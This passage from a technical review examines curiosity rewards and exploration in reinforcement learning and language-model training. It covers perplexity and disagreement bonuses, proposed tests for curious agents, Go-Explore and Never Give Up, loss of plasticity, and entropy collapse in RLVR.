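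CDE's other signal works with PPO, an algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the reward for an answer the model is still writing. The researchers gave this network several outputs, trained each on a different random sample of past answers, and used the standard deviation of their estimates as the bonus. The estimates should be close together for familiar kinds of answers and further apart for kinds the network has rarely seen. As expected, they varied more on questions from outside the training set than on the training problems.

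Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems and averaged its accuracy over four tests. The model scored 48.2% with plain GRPO, and adding the perplexity bonus raised this to 50.6%. It scored 46.5% with plain PPO, and adding the disagreement bonus raised this to between 46.6% and 48.6%, depending on the number of estimates. These gains are small, but the perplexity bonus helped more when the model had several tries. On AIME 2024, it raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 41.9% to 48.5%.

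The perplexity bonus improved average accuracy only when the researchers reduced or removed it during training. When they kept it constant, accuracy was 48.2%, the same as without it. Reducing it gradually gave 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on the schedule. The 50.6% came from keeping the bonus strong early on and then removing it abruptly. The model seems to have benefited from solutions it found while the bonus lasted, which could happen without it being any more inclined to explore at the end of training.

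### Training on human questions

Developers can also train a model to imitate curious people. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) used a framework called CUEST to compare questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions that language models wrote when told to act as someone from each country. The models' questions varied less from country to country and were closest to those of people in Western countries.

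The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions from Brazil, the United Kingdom and the Philippines, which reduced the distance between the model's questions and people's by up to half. Fine-tuning worked best when each training question followed a remark that could have prompted it.

Researchers tested whether a language model would ask questions by itself by giving it 70 remarks that invite a follow-up, such as one about a guest who walked straight into the kitchen at someone's house. The prompt called the model "a CURIOUS agent" but didn't tell it to ask anything. Without fine-tuning, the model never asked a question. After the researchers fine-tuned all its weights, it asked one in 20% of cases and otherwise tended to write that it was interested in the subject. In a third version, they left the original weights unchanged and trained only a small added component called an adapter.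 This version asked a question in 75% of cases. The two fine-tuned versions had learned from different sets of questions, so the adapter may not be the reason for the difference.

This large change in behaviour needed no reward for curiosity. But the model had learned from texts in which a question follows a remark, and the test measured whether it continued a remark with a question. The conversation ended after the question, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have used an answer.

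The questions improved accuracy on three tests of cultural knowledge. The fine-tuned model wrote questions about each test item, and the original model answered them before choosing its answer to the item. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 56.2% on one test, and by 3.5 and 0.6 percentage points on the other two. No information came from outside, since one model was answering the other. The procedure is therefore a method of reasoning, like the self-questioning that Wang and colleagues trained, and the results don't show whether the model seeks knowledge it lacks.

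### Varied output and learning about the world

Amayuelas and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, object to calling such methods curious. They point out that CDE computes its perplexity bonus from the model's own text. The bonus rewards unusual text, which an agent can produce without learning how anything in its environment works. They accept that variety is useful, for instance to keep a model from getting stuck on one poor approach.

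The objection applies equally to i-MENTOR and CD-RLHF, which also reward the novelty of what the model writes. It is weaker against CDE's disagreement bonus, because the estimates it compares predict the verdict of a checker outside the model. However, only the training algorithm uses these estimates, so they can't guide the finished model's choices.

Amayuelas and colleagues propose five requirements for a curious agent and a behavioural test for each of the first four.

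| Requirement | What the agent has to do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to an action | Ask for the prediction before the action and compare it with the result |
| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions during the session because of what it observes | See whether it predicts new cases better than a copy that didn't get the observations |
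| Act to learn | Choose actions partly for how much they will improve its predictions | Offer equally useful actions and see whether it prefers the most informative, then remove the signal behind that preference and see whether it disappears |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it has learned after the observations leave its input | Clear the input but keep its memory, which should preserve its accuracy, then clear both, which should not |
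| Choose what to investigate | Come up with its own questions | None proposed |

An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject someone else chose. The fifth applies only to open-ended research, where nobody has specified what to find out.

Their example is an agent that studies a new material. It could produce many different ideas, test them in any order and add each failed experiment to its input. Its behavior would be varied but not curious. A curious agent would keep several competing hypotheses, work out what each predicts for every experiment it could run, and choose the experiment it would learn the most from. It would then revise the hypotheses and use them to choose the next experiment.

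### Three replies to the objection

A language model already learns during a session, through in-context learning. Amayuelas and colleagues say this can meet the first two requirements, since the model's predictions improve as observations accumulate in its input. They argue that it doesn't meet the next two by itself, because the model still chooses its actions in order to complete the task, and the improvement is lost when the observations drop out of the input.

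Their claim about retention is better supported than their claim about the choice of actions. Whether a language model ever picks an action because it is informative is an empirical question that their proposed test would help answer. Their main thesis, that current language-model agents do not explore curiously, is therefore stronger than the verdict they recommend for untested systems, which is only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in them.

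Another reply is that coding agents do interact with an environment, since they run commands and see the results. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that interaction is necessary, but that the agent must also get better at predicting the results. They cite the experiment by Engländer and colleagues, in which agents ignored planted solutions, as evidence that agents don't get better at this. But that experiment recorded whether agents opened a file, and an agent may ignore a file and still learn a great deal about the rest of the system.

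The third reply is that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights and so improves its predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that these changes come too late to guide the agent in the session that produced the observation. This is true of ordinary fine-tuning, but training could still produce a model that explores well within a session, as meta-reinforcement learning does. Amayuelas and colleagues concede that such methods complicate their argument.

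### How much the definition decides

The requirement to retain what was learned would exclude a chatbot without memory, however inquisitively it behaved during a conversation. It would also exclude a person with severe amnesia, who can be curious about what is in a box even if they will have forgotten it by tomorrow. Developers could meet the requirement by letting the chatbot save its revised predictions to a file, but that wouldn't change why it looks for information.

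The requirement to act in order to learn separates curiosity from trying things at random, and experiments can show whether a system meets it. Whatever one thinks about memory, CD-RLHF, i-MENTOR and CDE give no reason to think that a model would meet it. In their training the model only writes replies or solutions, so it never has to choose between two sources of information.

Amayuelas and colleagues also propose, more modestly, that anyone who calls a system curious should state which requirements it meets. This would settle much of the argument over terminology. Researchers could keep the name CDE, for example, if they explained that its bonus measures how unusual an answer is.

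### Systems that come closer

Amayuelas and colleagues give *WorldLLM* (2025) as an example of a system that meets the first four requirements. It keeps a set of hypotheses, in ordinary language, about how an environment responds to actions, and a language model revises them after each round of observations. The system has no task reward and chooses its actions to find out where the hypotheses fail. Rewarding prediction error worked best. Rewarding learning progress worked less well because progress was hard to estimate. The language model's weights don't change, so any curiosity the system has comes from the program around the model.

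*SENSEI* (2025) instead uses a language model that also handles images to judge which of two scenes is more interesting, and a separate agent learns to predict these judgments. The agent is rewarded for reaching interesting scenes and for branching out from them to where it is least certain what will happen. In both test environments, it collected more task reward while exploring than Plan2Explore, a leading exploration method, although it wasn't yet being trained on the tasks. The agent stores what it learns in its weights. The language model supplies only human-like judgments of what is interesting, and the curious part of the system is again outside it.

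AutoDiscovery uses a language model's beliefs to guide its search for scientific findings in data sets. The model estimates the probability of a hypothesis, the program runs an experiment on real data, and the model estimates the probability again. The reward is the change in belief. If the probability rose from 0.3 to 0.8, for instance, the information gain would be 0.77 bits. Unlike a perplexity bonus, this reward depends on what the data show. But it also depends on how sensible the model's probabilities are, and a model that revised them too easily would produce high rewards whatever the experiment found.

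None of the three fully chooses its own questions, according to Amayuelas and colleagues. People specify which hypotheses WorldLLM can consider, and SENSEI's measure of what is interesting is fixed before it starts. AutoDiscovery comes closest, because it needs no research goal, but it works only on the data sets it is given.

### Learning progress from in-context learning

One could also train a policy directly on learning progress, using the in-context predictors that Elmoznino and colleagues studied. Their proofs assume an environment with hidden rules and a sequence model that makes ideal predictions from the observations so far.

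The reward they favour adds up how much an observation helps to predict each later one, compared with hiding it:

reward = Σ [ log p(later observation, with it) − log p(later observation, without it) ]

They prove that, on average,

reward = information gain + direct link − overlap

The direct link is how much the observation would help predict the next one even if the agent already knew the rules. In a maze, if you see that you are next to a fountain, you can predict that you will still be near it after one step. An agent could earn this part of the reward forever without learning anything about the maze. The overlap is what the agent would have learned from later observations anyway, and it vanishes as the sequence gets longer.

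No formula using a finite number of such predictions gives the exact information gain in every environment. Predicting only the distant future would weaken the direct link, since knowing that you are near the fountain now barely helps predict where you will be in an hour. But this reward becomes exact only when both the time gap and the number of predicted observations grow without limit, which the researchers consider impractical.

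The direct link disappears if the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state. The screen that shows mostly one colour is an example. Its first picture gave the agent 0.53 bits of information gain. The reward averages 0.32 bits if one more picture follows and 0.41 bits if two follow, and it approaches 0.53 bits as the sequence gets longer.

Schmidhuber's learning progress errs in the other direction. The sequence model can compute it here by estimating how likely the agent would be to see the same colour if it looked at the screen again. That probability rises from 0.5 to 0.82, which gives a reward of 0.71 bits. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, in environments of this kind, average information gain lies between the two rewards.

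Reading files comes close to meeting the condition. Opening legacy_7.dat shows the same contents no matter which files the agent opened before. Editing files and running programs don't meet it, because their results depend on what the agent has already changed. So this reward might suit an agent exploring a code base better than one repairing it.

### Experiments with noise

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards in three small environments. In one, the agent had to estimate an unknown function by choosing where to measure it, and the measurements were much noisier in some regions than in others. Training on surprise drew the agent to the noisy regions, and it ended up knowing less about the function than an agent that measured at random. With either of the rewards for learning, the agent did about as well as one trained directly on the final test of what it knew.

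In ordinary Mastermind, surprise worked as well as the other rewards, since the game contains no noise. The researchers then added an "evil" colour that made the feedback partly random. With this change, surprise did worse than random guessing, while the rewards for learning still worked. The results were similar in the third environment, Alchemy, where the agent finds out how potions transform stones.

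The agents faced a new function, code or set of rules in every game, so they had learned how to gather information and hadn't just memorised answers. This is the best evidence described here that training can produce a disposition to gather information, though only within one kind of game and in networks built for the purpose.

Large language models would be harder to use. Elmoznino and colleagues note that their predictions are often far from ideal, and that in-context learning improves predictions less and less as the input grows. A predictor trained on the results of random actions may also fail when a curious agent produces different data, which would make the reward least accurate where the agent had found something unusual.

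### What remains when the reward ends

Training leaves lasting changes in a model's weights, so some effect of a curiosity reward should remain after the reward is removed. Sun and colleagues found that models trained with such a reward, in a method called CD-RLHF, still gave more varied replies when tested on MT-Bench, a set of questions not used in training. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of distinct word sequences was 0.113, compared with 0.094 after ordinary RLHF. The other three models also gave more varied replies than the versions trained with ordinary RLHF. But the questions offered the models nothing to discover, so the results don't show whether the more varied replies came from curiosity.

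In the most successful version of CDE, training continued after the bonus had ended. The policy's entropy was steadier and its scores were higher than with a constant bonus. Dai and colleagues tested this on maths problems, though, where a model can try different solutions but can't look anything up.

A direct test could compare two copies of a model that have trained equally long and solve tasks equally well, but only one of which received a curiosity reward. Researchers would have both play a version of Molinaro and colleagues' potion game in which recipes have no further use, and count how many each copy learns. They would then train both copies only on ordinary tasks and repeat the game. A third copy, trained with random bonuses the same size as the curiosity rewards, would show whether any extra reward has this effect. Pathak and colleagues used this kind of control in their Doom maze.

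If the copy trained for curiosity still learned the most recipes after the additional training, its curiosity would have outlasted the reward. The perplexity bonus would most likely make no difference, because a model that has only written maths solutions has had no chance to learn that exploring is informative. A reward for learning progress would be more likely to make a difference, if the model could read files and run experiments during training.

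## Why does curiosity fade in reinforcement-learning agents?

Most curiosity rewards are designed to fade. An agent receives them for encountering unfamiliar things, and exploring makes those things familiar, so the reward gradually shrinks. That is fine once there is nothing left to learn. But the reward can also disappear while most of the environment is still unexplored, because the agent has forgotten the way to the unexplored parts or can't reach them reliably. And a network that has trained for a very long time may no longer be able to learn much from what it finds.

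### How a bonus runs out

The count bonus 1/√n falls from 1 on the first visit to a state to 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. It never reaches zero, but it soon becomes too small to matter. If the agent could earn a reward of 0.05 from its task in the time one visit takes, the task reward would exceed the bonus after 400 visits.

The RND bonus and learning progress also shrink as the agent learns its environment, though noise can keep a reward for surprise high. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an introduction to the field, describes "vanishing intrinsic rewards" as a weakness of the main kinds of bonus.

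What the agent does next depends on whether training continues. If training stops, the weights no longer change, so the agent keeps any habit of exploring it has learned. If training continues, the algorithm reinforces only actions that still bring reward. When task rewards are also rare, the agent has little to guide it. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Never Give Up* that it then falls back on undirected exploration, which means more or less random actions.

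### When the bonus should run out

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues still consider a vanishing bonus sensible in principle, since the goal is usually an agent that does its task well. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the bonus to encourage exploration early in training and fall to zero once the agent understands how its surroundings respond. A bonus that persists can change what the agent learns to do. For example, in a maze the agent knows completely, a permanent reward for moving around competes with the reward for reaching the exit.

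A lasting bonus can avoid this if it has a special form. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) draws on a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, in which the designer gives every state a score Φ and pays

bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Whatever the agent gains by entering a high-scoring state, it loses again by leaving. It can't profit from wandering in circles, so the best behaviour stays the same. A count bonus pays for every visit and takes nothing back, so it comes with no such guarantee.

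Researchers have not settled how quickly the curiosity bonus should fade. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the changing balance between curiosity and task reward as a gap in earlier research.

A shrinking count also doesn't measure how much is left to learn. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* with an imaginary machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off the display, and playing with the display, which gives no answer. The display produces random digits and colours by rules the agent already knows, so the agent can learn nothing from it.

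An agent that inspects sees the same blank reading almost every time, so its count bonus shrinks quickly. The display spreads the agent's visits over more kinds of observation, which keeps the bonus higher. Viteri and colleagues prove that over any period of at least 64 steps, an agent that maximises their version of the count bonus always skips the inspection. The example is artificial and concerns ideal agents, but the reason for the failure is general. The bonus measures how familiar an observation is, but an agent can still have important questions after its observations become familiar, and it can make new observations without learning anything from them.

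### Losing the way to what is left

In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) describe curiosity reward as a resource that the agent uses up. They suspect this is one reason curious agents still did badly at the hardest Atari games, and they name two ways exploration can fail.

In detachment, the agent loses track of a promising area. For example, an agent might start every attempt between two mazes. By chance it enters the western one first and learns from the curiosity reward to get halfway through. Then a few random actions take it into the eastern maze, where everything is new, and it explores that one to the end. Half of the western maze is still unexplored, but the agent has already used up the reward along the path to it. Training in the eastern maze has probably also overwritten what the network had learned about the western one, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

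Suppose this path is 50 squares long and the agent has visited each square 10,000 times. The whole path now offers a total bonus of 0.5, while the first ten squares beyond it would offer 10. The agent would go back for that larger bonus if it remembered those squares, but if it has forgotten them, its only incentive is the 0.01 on the next square. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, a 2022 survey, also attributes detachment to distant reward combined with forgetting. Ecoffet and colleagues say that gradually restoring the bonus may not help, because the agent could repeat the cycle.

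In derailment, the agent is still drawn to a distant place but can't get there. Training algorithms mix random actions into an agent's behaviour so that it discovers new things, but those actions also disrupt long, precise routes. If 1% of actions are random and a single one ruins the attempt, the agent completes a 100-step route 37% of the time and a 500-step route 0.7% of the time. Reducing the randomness makes the agent more likely to arrive, but it discovers less once it's there.

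### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore separates returning to a place from exploring beyond it. The program keeps an archive of the places the agent has reached and the best route to each. It repeatedly picks a place, returns the agent there without any random actions, then lets it explore and adds any new places to the archive. To keep the archive manageable on Atari, the program shrinks each image to a coarse grey picture and treats images that produce the same picture as one place. The program never permanently abandons a place, because each one keeps some chance of selection however often the agent has been there.

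In a game, the quickest way to return to an earlier point is to load a saved state of the simulator. Routes found this way may fail when the game behaves slightly differently, so a later phase trains a network on them under random disturbances.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) report in *First return, then explore* that the resulting networks beat the average human in all 11 difficult Atari games they were trained on. The researchers also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf, and it quickly found ways to do so. An agent with a count bonus and the same division into places found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's exploration phase used. It earned bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which the researchers attribute to derailment.

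Loading saved states is a large advantage that a real robot wouldn't have. A version that had to travel back to those states by itself still averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall!, although the researchers helped it by defining places by room number, position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, keys. *First Go, then Post-Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) isolated one part of the idea, exploring after arrival, by switching it on and off within the same algorithm. Agents reached more varied states with it on.

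Go-Explore keeps exploration going without making the finished agent curious. The training program stores the archive of visited states, and the final network learns to score points along routes the program has already found.

### A bonus that comes back

Never Give Up changes the bonus itself by giving the agent a memory that starts each episode empty. The agent receives a bonus of about 1/√n for its nth visit to similar states within an episode, so a corridor it has walked thousands of times brings the full bonus again in the next episode. The method multiplies this bonus by a factor based on RND, which is as high as 5 for states that are new over the agent's whole life. The factor falls no lower than 1 for familiar states, so the bonus never disappears permanently.

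In the two mazes, the agent would therefore receive rewards again in every episode for taking the path west, and could receive up to five times as much in the unexplored half. It would also receive rewards again in the familiar eastern maze, so it may still waste time there.

A permanent curiosity bonus could ruin the agent's play, so Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained one network to follow up to 32 policies that weighted curiosity differently. They measured the agent's score using a policy that gave curiosity zero weight. The table compares this agent's average scores, rounded to the nearest hundred, with those of Go-Explore and of the same underlying agent using only RND's lifelong bonus.

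| Game | RND bonus only | Never Give Up | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 15,600 | 14,100 | 7,600 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 10,400 | 10,400 | 43,800 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 8,400 | 7,000 |
| Private Eye | 19,500 | 100,000 | 95,800 |
| Solaris | 4,300 | 4,900 | 19,700 |
| Venture | 2,700 | 1,700 | 2,300 |

Go-Explore could load saved states in training but faced a harder version of the games when tested, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others. The first two columns are more informative. The returning bonus greatly raised scores in Pitfall! and Private Eye but made no difference in Montezuma's Revenge, and the agent did worse with it in Venture. A version with a single policy also scored 9,400 in Pitfall! and 60,600 in Private Eye, so the 32 policies aren't the main reason for those gains.

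In Pitfall!, the Never Give Up agent crossed 14 rooms before its first reward. But lasting curiosity hurt its performance in games where points are easy to find. In Breakout, it scored 533, compared with 838 for the same agent without a curiosity reward. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that learning to explore interfered with learning to score, even though the policies for each had different goals. They suggest that a future agent might stop exploring once exploring no longer improves its play, which would require it to detect when that happens.

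### When the network stops learning

A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which it loses old knowledge. The *Nature* paper *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested for this problem systematically.

In one experiment, a network used 1,200 examples to learn to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses, and then moved on to another pair. The tasks didn't get harder, so lower accuracy on later pairs would mean the network had become worse at learning. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, depending on the training settings.

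In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes the original network began to fall behind, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

A simulated ant learned to walk with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers also use in RLHF. It improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. The task hadn't changed, but an agent's network has to keep adapting because the agent's experience changes with its behaviour.

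Many units in the failing networks had become dormant (almost never active), and the weights in the ant's network kept growing. Dohare and colleagues therefore tried resetting the least-used units to random starting values during training. In the 100-class experiment, resetting about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates eliminated the loss. The ant kept improving throughout training when they combined the resets with a small penalty on large weights.

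*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) connects the problem to growing weights. If the weights grow tenfold, an update of the same size makes only a tenth of the proportional change. Raising the learning rate again can restore much of the learning seen early in training. *FIRE* (2026) lists other warning signs, including internal representations that become less varied, and describes remedies that reset weights or keep them within limits.

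*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when tasks change gradually, and that blending old tasks into new ones can reduce it. The paper also mentions layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal activity, as a proposed remedy. However, Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made the loss worse in their tests, so the effect probably depends on the kind of normalisation or the setting.

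None of Dohare and colleagues' agents had a curiosity reward, but plasticity loss should affect such rewards. If the network that makes predictions can't learn, an agent rewarded for learning progress gets no reward even in places with a lot to learn, so it has no reason to stay there. An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep returning to things it should have mastered long ago, because its errors would remain high. How far this applies to language models is unclear. Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of them impossible because each training run costs millions of dollars.

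### A supply of new problems

Oudeyer and colleagues observe that adults still do crossword puzzles for their own sake. A finished crossword is no longer very interesting, but the next one is. Agents that set their own goals could stay curious in the same way, as long as they keep finding goals they can't yet achieve.

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) proposes a program that invents its own problems. The program looks for a new task together with a change to its problem solver, and accepts the pair only if the old solver can't do the task and the changed one can, without losing any earlier skill. Copying an input may qualify at first, but once the solver can copy anything, copying becomes boring in the sense that the program no longer accepts it. Doing an old task with less time or memory also counts as new.

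The supply of tasks is potentially endless, but the program may spend much of its time checking that it hasn't lost old skills. It also takes the first suitable task it finds, which favours simple tasks, and the basic rule doesn't require them to be useful. Schmidhuber hopes that skills learned in play will help with tasks people set later, and he allows people to add such tasks.

A language model can also propose goals. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) sets itself a goal after reading the user's message, and can save notes in a file for later runs. Its curiosity comes from an instruction in the prompt to explore and read files. Unlike a novelty bonus, this instruction doesn't shrink with use, but the model didn't learn it by exploring.

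### Choosing goals by learning progress

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language model to choose which goals to practise. It played in Little-Zoo, a text world where it could pick up objects, grow plants and use them to raise animals. There were 25,000 goals, and 80% were impossible, for instance because there was no water for the plants. A second copy of the model learned to estimate the agent's chance of success at each goal. The program then favoured goals with high learning progress:

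learning progress = | estimated success now − estimated success earlier |

A goal whose success rate has risen from 0.3 to 0.5 scores 0.2, the size of the change. Mastered and impossible goals score zero because their success rates don't change. A skill that has dropped from 0.9 to 0.6 scores 0.3, so the agent practises it again, which partly counters forgetting.

After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method that reached at least 90% success on every type of goal without experts first grouping the goals. A method that had the experts' groups learned faster.

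Learning progress can fall to zero while an agent still has goals left to learn. In one test, after 50,000 episodes, the agent could pick things up and grow plants but hadn't mastered raising animals, and its learning progress was zero for every goal. It had to find the next learnable goal by chance, and only 0.8% of the goals involved raising animals. Experts had sorted the goals into five groups, with all the impossible goals in one and the animal goals in two others, so picking a group at random gave a 40% chance of choosing one with animal goals. MAGELLAN always picks at least a fifth of its goals at random, so it keeps searching, but slowly.

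Gaven and colleagues warn against applying their findings to real-world learning, because they used a small model with 248 million parameters in a tightly controlled world. They also supplied all the goals, so the agent could only choose among them and would eventually run out. The program that chose the goals ran during training, and the experiments didn't test whether the trained model would seek out unfamiliar goals without it.

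## Does a language model's exploration level off as training goes on?

During training, the variety of a model's answers usually falls and then levels off. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), most of the fall often happens within the first few hundred updates, and test scores level off at about the same time. Developers can keep the variety up, but the scores sometimes level off anyway. These are measurements of variety and don't show whether curiosity levels off.

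### How reward narrows a policy

Suppose a model solving a maths problem assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three possible next tokens. The entropy, H = −Σ p × ln p, is 0.80. (Studies of language models usually use natural logarithms, so an even split between two options has an entropy of 0.69 instead of 1 bit.) If the model picks the most likely token and gets the answer right, training makes that token even more likely. Raising its probability to 0.8 and shrinking the others in proportion lowers the entropy to 0.63. If the model succeeds with the least likely token, raising that token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 in the same way increases the entropy to 0.92.

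Hao, Wang and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) that entropy tends to fall when training rewards a likely token or penalises an unlikely one, and to rise when it rewards an unlikely token or penalises a likely one.

These effects don't cancel out, because the model picks likely tokens more often. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, also found that Qwen3-4B-Base was consistently more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Rewarding the right answers therefore lowered entropy more than penalising the wrong ones raised it. A solution that has become more likely also comes up more often and is rewarded more often, which makes it more likely still. Researchers call the result entropy collapse.

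A limit in the training algorithms makes the collapse in entropy worse. PPO and GRPO stop pushing a token's probability once it has changed by a set proportion, typically 20%, in one round of updates. A token at 0.7 can rise to 0.84, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so a useful but rare token gains very little. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) raised the upper limit to 28% when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and entropy rose instead of collapsing. Loosening the lower limit by the same amount, which lets training push unlikely tokens down further, made the collapse worse. They also found that less varied training problems led to lower entropy.

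### A formula for the plateau

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and programming problems. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the improvement in scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. The first 800 updates, a third of the training, accounted for more than 93% of both.

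They found that a simple formula related a model's score R to its entropy H:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. The term exp(H) is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has at each token, so under the formula, the model's score rises as that number falls. The table uses invented values, a = 0.2 and b = 0.8.

| Entropy H | exp(H) | Score R |
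|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

Entropy can't go below zero, so this model can't score more than b − a = 0.60, however long it trains.

The formula predicted scores well in the team's own experiments. For the Qwen2.5 models, the team fitted it to the first 36 training steps and predicted scores over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in programming. The formula's constants stayed the same when the team switched algorithms, and changed smoothly with model size.

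A close fit doesn't show that running out of entropy causes the plateau. Entropy and scores both change quickly at first and slowly later, and a formula with two adjustable constants can link many pairs of curves like that. Cui and colleagues also limit the formula to training without intervention to keep entropy up, and they mention that other researchers saw different patterns. They don't consider the ceiling an inherent limit of reinforcement learning. Testing whether entropy itself affects scores requires changing it and measuring the result.

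### Improving without losing entropy

Jin and colleagues made such a change by setting a floor at the entropy Qwen2.5-Math-7B had before training. Whenever entropy was below the floor, the algorithm added a reward for entropy and kept increasing its weight until entropy recovered. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then came back and fluctuated around its starting value. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary run, which had improved quickly and then stalled.

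With fixed constants, the formula predicts that scores can't improve while entropy stays the same. The experiment therefore shows that scores can improve without a loss of entropy, at least for this model and this kind of problem.

More entropy isn't always better, though. Jin and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy, which can range from −1 to 1. It was −0.89 on a programming test, 0.63 on a test of following instructions and only 0.05 on AIME 2025. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes work in which performance improved when researchers deliberately lowered entropy.

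In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six RLVR algorithms on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The algorithms' ranking by entropy didn't match their ranking by accuracy. One algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of training, yet its models still solved 61% and 71% of the MATH500 problems, which shows that a model with almost no entropy can still be useful. The team trained each model only once, so small differences between the algorithms mean little.

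### Keeping entropy in a useful range

Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which limit updates on the tokens that lower entropy most. According to the *Recipe* page in the documentation of verl, an open-source training library, the methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 percentage points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, KL-Cov raised the larger model's score from 21.8% to 36.8%.

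These methods don't always work. When Yu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with Clip-Cov, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. The model had started writing until it hit the length limit, and it almost never gave an answer in the required format.

Li and colleagues control entropy more directly, by choosing which answers the model learns from. If entropy is below a target range, their method, Entrocraft, discards the answers that did better than average. If entropy is above the range, it discards the ones that did worse. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's percentage scores on AIME 2025 during training, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

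| Method | 100,000 samples | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 9.9 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 9.6 | 12.3 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 10.9 | 12.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| GRPO with Entrocraft | 13.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 16.2 |

Plain GRPO stopped improving after 100,000 samples, while all three methods that preserve entropy kept improving. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, but the gap is wide. Entrocraft also scored higher on the larger MATH500 test, with 79.9% against 76.6%.

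The best schedule still let entropy fall linearly from about 0.6 to 0.2. When Li and colleagues tried to hold it at 0.5, training became unstable after 200,000 samples. By then the model got most problems right, leaving too few wrong answers to use for raising entropy. Exploration, as measured by entropy, may have to decline somewhat for a long run to stay stable, though Jin and colleagues held it steady in their experiment.

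Entropy can also get too high. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, a version of GRPO with a higher upper limit. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it was still high and unstable, but performance had stopped improving. Early in training, the model was often uncertain at words like "wait" and "perhaps", and later at more formulaic ones like "so" and "let". A plateau in scores therefore doesn't prove that a model has run out of variety.

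GRPO compares each answer with the group's average reward. Their remedy, quantile advantage estimation, uses a cut-off instead. With the cut-off they used as an illustration, the model learns only from the right answers to a problem if at most 60% are right, and otherwise only from the wrong ones. For example, if two of eight answers are right, the six wrong ones have no effect. Overall, about 80% of answers had no effect on the weights. The method stabilised entropy and improved accuracy on single attempts, but accuracy over 16 attempts stayed about the same, so the gain was mainly in reliability.

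Developers can also start reinforcement learning from a model with more varied outputs. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on correct solutions to which the models assigned low probability, which raised their starting entropy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 26.2% accuracy on single attempts, compared with 20.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the lead was still about 6 points after RLVR.

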